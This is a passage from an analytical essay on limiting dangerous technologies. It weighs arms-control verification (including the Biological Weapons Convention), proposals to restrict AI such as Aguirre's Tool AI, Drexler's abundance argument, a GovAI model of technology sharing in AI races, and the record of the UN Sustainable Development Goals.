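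The theory has other weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe themselves sorted the technologies, already knowing the outcomes. Three of the six episodes in which they expected agreement through inspections produced none, although they argue that governments had other reasons not to want limits on early firearms or hypersonic weapons. The theory also concerns whether countries can reach an agreement they can check, and explains little about whether it will last. Long-range missiles are in the group most favourable to agreement, yet MIRVs defeated the purpose of the freeze within a few years.

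### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. An earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had banned only their use in war. The convention provided for no inspectors. It lets members work with dangerous germs for medicine and defence, so the same flask of anthrax can be legal or illegal depending on how its owner intends to use it.

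The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which officially did civilian research and made vaccines. Over the next two decades Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and used new genetic engineering methods to develop germs for weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of Biopreparat's directors defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

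Both of Vaynman and Volpe's variables help explain this. Biopreparat could disguise weapons work as vaccine research because the two need similar skills and equipment. When British and American experts toured several of its institutes in 1991, their hosts told them the work was defensive, and the visit did not settle whether that was true. Close inspection would also have exposed drug companies' secrets, since biotechnology had spread through medicine and farming.

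But the theory predicts that governments will not agree in such conditions, and here they did. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support anyway, because nobody could verify compliance. Their prediction is then hard to refute, because it would be right whether governments signed nothing or signed something weak. A better explanation is that the United States gave up very little by signing. President Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, when his advisers considered such weapons unreliable and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

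Chemical weapons give another reason to doubt the theory. Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical and biological agents similarly, as weapons with a narrow military role that are closely related to substances used throughout civilian industry. Yet they put chemical technology among those with few uses, where inspections are acceptable, and biotechnology after 1953 in the dead zone. The 1993 ban on chemical weapons has inspectors, though chemical companies lobbied to limit what they could see. If chemistry belongs in the dead zone too, that ban is a serious exception, and inspections of biotechnology may be more workable than the theory implies.

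The convention may still have done some good. AI Impacts notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme, and that the taboo against these weapons is among the strongest. Secrecy makes a programme slower and more expensive, and a government cannot threaten anyone with weapons it is hiding. Even so, the Soviet case shows that a determined government could do a great deal in secret.

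### Whether anyone could verify limits on AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket may look much like one that plans them for an army, and the differences are in code that neither owner wants to show. AI is also spreading through so many weapons and products that an inspector could learn about far more than the systems a treaty covers. They think these obstacles will remain even after governments better understand what AI can do.

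AI Impacts is more optimistic. It argues that frightening technologies often stall, usually after a deliberate effort, and that the rest of society carries on much as before. It also thinks governments could track the chips that leading models need. If a ban drove money and talent out of AI, training methods would also improve much more slowly.

Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about governments losing the ability to restrain AI) argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause on AI would probably require a worldwide police state, because research would move abroad and better methods would make powerful AI possible on ordinary computers. AI Impacts answers that nuclear power and human challenge trials stalled without one. It concedes that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and that AI is easier to copy and to work on remotely than most technologies.

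Maas's work reveals a weakness in the comparison between AI and nuclear power. He finds that restraint has been easier where a technology took a long time to develop and produced nothing to sell in the meantime, where one institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. Several AI companies compete, and they sell each model while they work on the next. A utility that cancelled a reactor could burn coal instead, but an AI company that stops improving its models may lose its customers to one that continues.

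The two sides disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. Vaynman and Volpe are thinking of a treaty that limits military AI and leaves civilian AI alone, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. Scher and colleagues propose halting all large training runs, whatever the model's purpose, so inspectors would need to know only how much computing was going on. The study of 24 technologies cannot show whether that would work, because it left out components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe say that no international agreement limits such components, but they add that governments have had little reason to want one.

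If a limit drops the distinction between military and civilian use, everyone gives up the civilian benefits as well. Inspection could still expose secrets, because the data centres inspectors would visit may also serve banks, hospitals and armies. AI companies have been reluctant to show everything even to evaluators they invited in.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what countries do instead of what they have. For example, governments could agree not to use AI to attack one another's power grids. They could notice a blackout without inspecting any models, although they might struggle to prove who caused it, and they could respond only after the damage was done. Countries might accept that risk for a cyberattack they can recover from. Such an agreement would not satisfy those who want a ban because they fear an AI system that nobody could stop after its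 first serious failure.

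## Whether better alternatives and shared goals make restraint last

People who want to limit a technology often hear that they should also offer something attractive. The offer can take three forms. A substitute does the same job as the restrained technology, as HFCs do in a refrigerator. A share of benefits gives people something else they want if they hold back, as when the United States sold reactor fuel to countries that accepted inspections. An aspirational goal describes a future that everyone agrees to work towards, without limiting anything.

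| Offer | Effect on demand for the restrained technology | What someone loses by breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | lowers it | nothing, because they can still buy the substitute |
| Share of benefits | leaves it largely unchanged | the benefits, if the supplier is willing to stop them |
| Aspirational goal | little or none | perhaps some reputation |

Confusing a share of a technology's benefits with a substitute for it makes it hard to learn from past cases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with nuclear power, which is a share of the benefits but not a substitute for the bomb, because a power station does not deter an enemy. The nearest substitute was an American promise to defend an ally, which came from alliances outside the treaty. Japan and West Germany had both offers, so their restraint is weak evidence that either one works alone.

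### The argument for alternatives

The case for offering an alternative has four premises:

1. A bare limit leaves people still wanting what it forbids.
2. Their unmet demand pays for workarounds.
3. An alternative makes a workaround less valuable.
4. People who gain from the alternative then defend the rule.

A limit on a consumer good usually leaves demand for it intact. Savers in 1975 wanted market rates of interest whether or not their neighbours were getting them. This is less true of weapons, because much of the demand for them comes from a rival's weapons. A navy that wants battleships mainly because its rival is building them will want fewer if the rival stops. A limit on both sides can therefore remove part of the demand without offering an alternative, which helps explain why the ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. But it cannot satisfy a government that wants more than security, as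 Japan's did in the 1930s.

The second premise, that circumvention comes from demand a rule has frustrated, fits money-market funds and smuggled chips, because frustrated customers paid the sellers. It does not fit cases where new technology erodes a limit. Missiles with multiple warheads and cheaper AI training methods did not come from frustrated demand, so an alternative would not have prevented them. An alternative can even speed up erosion if it funds the same research.

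### AI tools in place of general autonomous systems

The better an alternative does the job of a restricted technology, the less people gain by getting around the restriction. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a substitute for the most dangerous kind of AI. He wants to prevent the development of superintelligence and of any AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and capable. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these features.

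A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but does nothing else. Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of the three features. Systems with two, such as a very capable general model that only answers questions, would be more useful but need much more careful management.

People would have to make the important decisions, and any autonomous system would need guaranteed limits on what it could do. By a guarantee, Aguirre means an estimated probability of failure and a reason to trust the estimate, as engineers provide for other dangerous machines. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can now prove such things only about short programs, but Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for long ones.

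He thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there. Biologists and doctors with better tools could still find new treatments, though more slowly, and he accepts that the delay is a real drawback. But people could build more powerful AI later if they learned to do it safely, and they might not recover from building it too soon.

Aguirre also wants governments to pay for the alternative. He proposes an American "Apollo project" that would develop security features for chips, methods for proving that software is safe, and AI for scientific research. It would also rewrite existing software to be verifiably secure. To spread the gains, companies could pay the people whose data trained their models, and governments could invest some of the tax from AI companies in a fund that pays dividends to the public.

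Tool AI would meet the demand for better medicine more fully than the demand for cheaper labour. An employer saves most when a system can replace a worker without needing supervision. Aguirre expects AI to replace many fewer jobs outright under his proposal. That is good for workers, but it also means employers would still want what the rule forbids.

A tool can also be very close to the forbidden system, as in uranium enrichment. A programmer can turn a model that answers questions into an autonomous agent by writing software that carries out each answer and prompts the model for the next step. A rule against autonomous agents would have to cover this software as well as the models, and far more people can write it than can train a leading model.

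Work on alternatives can also erode a limit. Aguirre expects that limits on computing power would lead companies to spend their money on improving smaller systems. Some of the methods they found would probably also help someone build a forbidden system with less computing power. Research on substitutes for CFCs had no such side effect, because learning to make HFCs cheaply did not make CFCs harder to control.

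In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that keeping AI under human control would remove the main danger. He argues that the amount of power a system confers matters most, whoever is using it. An obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" in technology.

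Nielsen's objection is strongest against superintelligence, which Aguirre would also forbid, but it applies to powerful tools too. Aguirre accepts part of it. He wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models because users can remove their safeguards after release. His alternative would therefore need its own restraint, which some people would try to circumvent. Still, a substitute can be worth having even if it causes some harm, as was the case with HFCs.

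### Who would defend the rule

Companies that sell an alternative to a restricted technology have reason to defend the restriction when they would be worse off without it. DuPont and ICI, for example, had invested in substitutes that cost more than CFCs, so they would have lost money if governments had let cheap CFCs back onto the market.

Nvidia, by contrast, earned billions of dollars from the permitted H20 but would have earned more by selling its best chips, so it argued against the limits. The companies with the most to gain from keeping Nvidia out of China were Chinese chip designers, whom the controls were meant to hold back.

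Under Aguirre's proposal, companies such as OpenAI would probably behave more like Nvidia. They could sell tools, but they could also profit from the more autonomous systems the rule would forbid. A company that made only specialised medical software would have more reason to support the rule, because a general system might replace its product. Aguirre says that many developers are already building tools on the unstated assumption that nobody will build anything much more powerful. These developers could defend the rule, but only if they came to see more powerful systems as a threat to their business.

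### Drexler's argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that AI could produce so much wealth that fighting over it would make little sense. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference, he looked for futures that almost everyone would prefer to the present. "Paretotopian" combines "utopia" with the name of Vilfredo Pareto, an economist who studied changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

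In Drexler's example, two parties divide the world's resources. Suppose each starts with half. The table shows what happens to one of them if the total grows by 50 percent or by a factor of a thousand. It measures satisfaction in doublings of resources, assuming each doubling is worth as much as the last.

| Share of the new total | Total grows by 50 percent | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
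| 50 percent | 1.5 times as much as before (+0.6 doublings) | 1,000 times as much (+10.0) |
| 90 percent | 2.7 times as much (+1.4) | 1,800 times as much (+10.8) |
| 10 percent | 0.3 times as much (−1.7) | 200 times as much (+7.6) |

With modest growth, a party more than doubles its gain by taking 90 percent of the total, and leaves the other much poorer than it was. With thousandfold growth, even the party with 10 percent becomes 200 times richer, and the other party increases its already enormous gain by less than a tenth by taking 90 percent. Drexler adds that greed provokes conflict, so a party that tries for 90 percent risks losing a great deal for a small improvement.

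However, the step from 50 to 90 percent is worth the same 0.8 doublings in both columns. A later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes in a note that this simple measure of satisfaction does not support the conclusion. The essay relies instead on the observation that someone with an income of $100,000 a year would care far more about getting $200,000 than about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. This is plausible for personal spending, but less so for governments, which can always find uses for more money.

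The argument about risk can work without that assumption, but it depends on what a conflict would destroy. Suppose a failed attempt to take 90 percent starts a war that wipes out all the growth and leaves both parties where they began. With modest growth, the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 41 percent chance of success. With thousandfold growth, it needs more than 92 percent. Now suppose the war destroys nothing and the loser gets 10 percent. The attempt then needs a 73 percent chance with either amount of growth.

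A race to build AI may be closer to the second case. A country can try to get ahead by developing AI faster, without fighting anyone, and the country that comes second may still become much richer. The prospect of growth gives both countries a reason to slow down only if they believe racing could cause a disaster that destroys that growth.

The timing of growth also matters. At 3.5 percent a year, roughly the historical rate given in the essay, the world economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold. According to the essay, leaders must see the whole expansion as a single decision. But a thousandfold increase amounts to about seventeen successive increases of 50 percent, and leaders who dealt with them one at a time would face the incentives in the first column each time.

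Some things that governments want do not become more plentiful as wealth grows. A country with nine times its neighbour's resources has the same advantage whatever the total, and may be able to use it to dominate that neighbour. Drexler admits that the desire for power over others "remains problematic", but argues that advanced technology could provide defences so effective that a poorer country would have nothing to fear from a richer one. If he is right, military superiority would lose much of its value. But he leaves the details to further work, and until somebody supplies them, a government would be taking a large risk by accepting a smaller share.

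Drexler wanted people to prepare for such a future through unofficial talks between countries, so that draft agreements would be ready when progress in AI discredited the old assumptions. By September 2026 heads of government were discussing AI, but President Trump still treated it as a race to win. Drexler had hoped to avoid this reaction, but he had expected a better one only if people had prepared.

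### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Greater benefits can also make a race harder to prevent. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from GovAI, models two states trying to build transformative AI, which would give the first to reach it a lasting advantage. One state, the leader, starts with more knowledge than the other, the laggard.

In each round, both states decide whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces an ordinary discovery, which is useful at once, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the breakthrough, and neither state knows in advance which one will be. An ordinary discovery is worth twice as much to a state that keeps it to itself as to one that shares it.

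The two states can avoid a race by making a deal. The laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. This keeps the gap between them constant until the leader makes the breakthrough, which it does not share. If either state breaks the deal, the agreement ends and they usually race.

The leader gains because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one state experiments, and it shares only what it has tested.

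Whether they can make this deal depends mainly on how much ordinary discoveries are worth and how far apart the two states are:

| Value of ordinary discoveries | When the states can avoid a race |
|---|---|
| Low | when the laggard is far enough behind, sometimes without any sharing |
| Middling | if at all, only when the gap is neither too small nor too large |
| Very high compared with the risks | never |

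In the middle case, a laggard that is close behind would rather try to win. If it is far behind, the leader has little to fear from it and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. A gap can suit both only if discoveries are frequent, each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough, and winning matters a great deal. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a deal works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. If losing the race would be only a quarter as bad, no gap works, because the leader is no longer worried enough to share.

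The prospect of large gains can therefore speed up a race. If ordinary AI becomes more profitable, the laggard has more reason to do its own research and the leader has more reason to keep its discoveries secret. Drexler reaches a more hopeful conclusion because he assumes that conflict would put the gains at risk, whereas in the GovAI model each state can collect much of the benefit while racing.

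Paying the laggard to stop research may not work as well as sharing technology with it. While the laggard does no research, the leader pulls further ahead, until it no longer fears the laggard and stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it plans to resume research just before the payments end. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so the deal may collapse before it begins. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. With other parameter values in the model, money works and sharing does not.

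Stafford and Trager also examined what happens when one state cannot see whether the other is keeping the deal. If the laggard might do research in secret, the deal can still hold when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be very harmful. If the leader might hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at fixed intervals. That deal may eventually fail through bad luck, because the laggard can't distinguish a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating. These results show that a deal is possible without full monitoring, but not how likely the necessary conditions are in practice.

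Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical example. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons, and the superpowers added the promise of civilian nuclear technology after other governments demanded something in return. Stafford and Trager cite research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that some countries joined to get the technology. They did so after India's 1974 nuclear test, when most major suppliers began to require buyers to join non-proliferation agreements. Her finding suggests that the promise of technology attracted members partly because suppliers withheld the technology from countries that stayed out.

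A similar offer to China would be worth less. The United States could offer only knowledge that Chinese companies lack, and they already get a good deal of American knowledge from published research and by distilling American models.

Sharing can also spread the dangerous capability. The model partly depends on this, because the laggard can enforce the deal only if it stays close to the leader. Civilian nuclear assistance had this effect in India. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies linking such assistance to weapons programmes, but note that Fuhrmann also found a lower risk among countries that had joined the treaty.

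The leader could reduce this danger by letting the laggard use its AI over the internet without showing how it works. Stafford and Trager mention this option but do not model it. It would give the leader more control, but the laggard would have less reason to trust the offer because the leader could cut off access at any time. China's reluctance to buy H200 chips suggests that this concern matters. The laggard could also train its own AI on the model's answers, a technique called distillation.

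Some governments would refuse to give up the race on any of these terms. The laggard in the model accepts permanent inferiority in exchange for useful technology. Stafford and Trager point out that a small country with a powerful ally might agree to this. But a great power that wanted military superiority could not get it from a deal that guaranteed its rival's victory.

The deal also leaves the leader free to build transformative AI. The deal would help if the main danger came from two states rushing, but much less if the technology itself were too dangerous for anyone to build. Stafford and Trager say a complete ban might be better for humanity in the most dangerous areas of research.

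### What the Sustainable Development Goals have changed

A shared goal requires much less than any of these bargains. In 2015 all 193 members of the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger, according to AP's *In 2015, Obama committed the US to achieving UN global goals*. The goals have 169 more specific targets, most of them due by 2030. Governments report on their own progress and face no penalty for missing a target. Because the goals mostly involve doing more of something, they are only an indirect test of whether a shared goal can support a limit.

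In 2022, 61 scholars published a review of more than 3,000 studies of the political effects of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They looked for changes in how people talked about development, in laws and policies, and in institutions such as ministries, and found mostly changes in how people talked. Governments tended to choose the goals that matched their existing plans, and there was little evidence that the goals had redirected much money. Campaigners did use the goals to hold some governments to account.

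Many of the studies assumed that the goals had caused any change after 2015 that matched them. This would tend to exaggerate the goals' influence, which makes the finding of a small effect more convincing. But the review covered only studies published by April 2021, which was early for reforms that take many years.

Later research has mostly agreed. A six-year European project examined, among other things, how 276 international organisations responded to the goals. CORDIS's *Global Governance through Goals?* reports that the project found "only limited steering effects" and that many organisations cited the goals to justify what they were already doing. Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026), in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?*, say the goals are in serious crisis but have begun to take root in some institutions. They point out that the European Union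 and many countries still use them in their policies.

The world will miss most of the targets. A UN report in July 2026 found that, of the 139 targets with enough data, 36 percent were on track or making moderate progress, 49 percent were moving too slowly and 15 percent had gone backwards, according to allAfrica's *'Shared Blueprint for Peace'* (2026). Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026) reports that the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN-backed research group, expects the world to meet only 16 percent by 2030. This is lower than the UN's 36 percent partly because moderate progress is not enough to meet a target.

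Xinhua's *UN report shows uneven, insufficient progress on SDGs* (2026) describes real gains since 2015, including a 30 percent fall in new HIV infections by 2024 and a rise in internet access from 40 to 74 percent of the world's population. It is hard to know how much the goals contributed, because every country adopted them at once, leaving no comparison group. Phone companies, for example, had their own reasons to find new customers. Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, said that the goals deliver results when they have "political will and resources" behind them. But much of the money never came. Public aid was supposed to attract far larger private investment, but The Loop's *The Sustainable Development Goals at 10* says that investors have shown little interest in financing the goals on that scale.

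According to Lafortune and Sachs, 190 countries submitted voluntary reviews of their progress on the goals, but the United States never did. In March 2025 it told the General Assembly that it "rejects and denounces" the goals. Besheer (2025), in *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena*, reports that it voted against a resolution for an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence that reaffirmed the goals. Later that year, the American delegation at a UN disarmament committee objected to passages in 16 resolutions because they mentioned the goals, gender or another UN agreement (United States, *Explanation of vote*).

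Most other countries have kept their commitment to the goals since the United States rejected them. This was easy because a government that wanted clean water for its people still wants it. A limit on weapons or AI is harder to keep after a rival leaves, because the countries that still observe it may fall behind.
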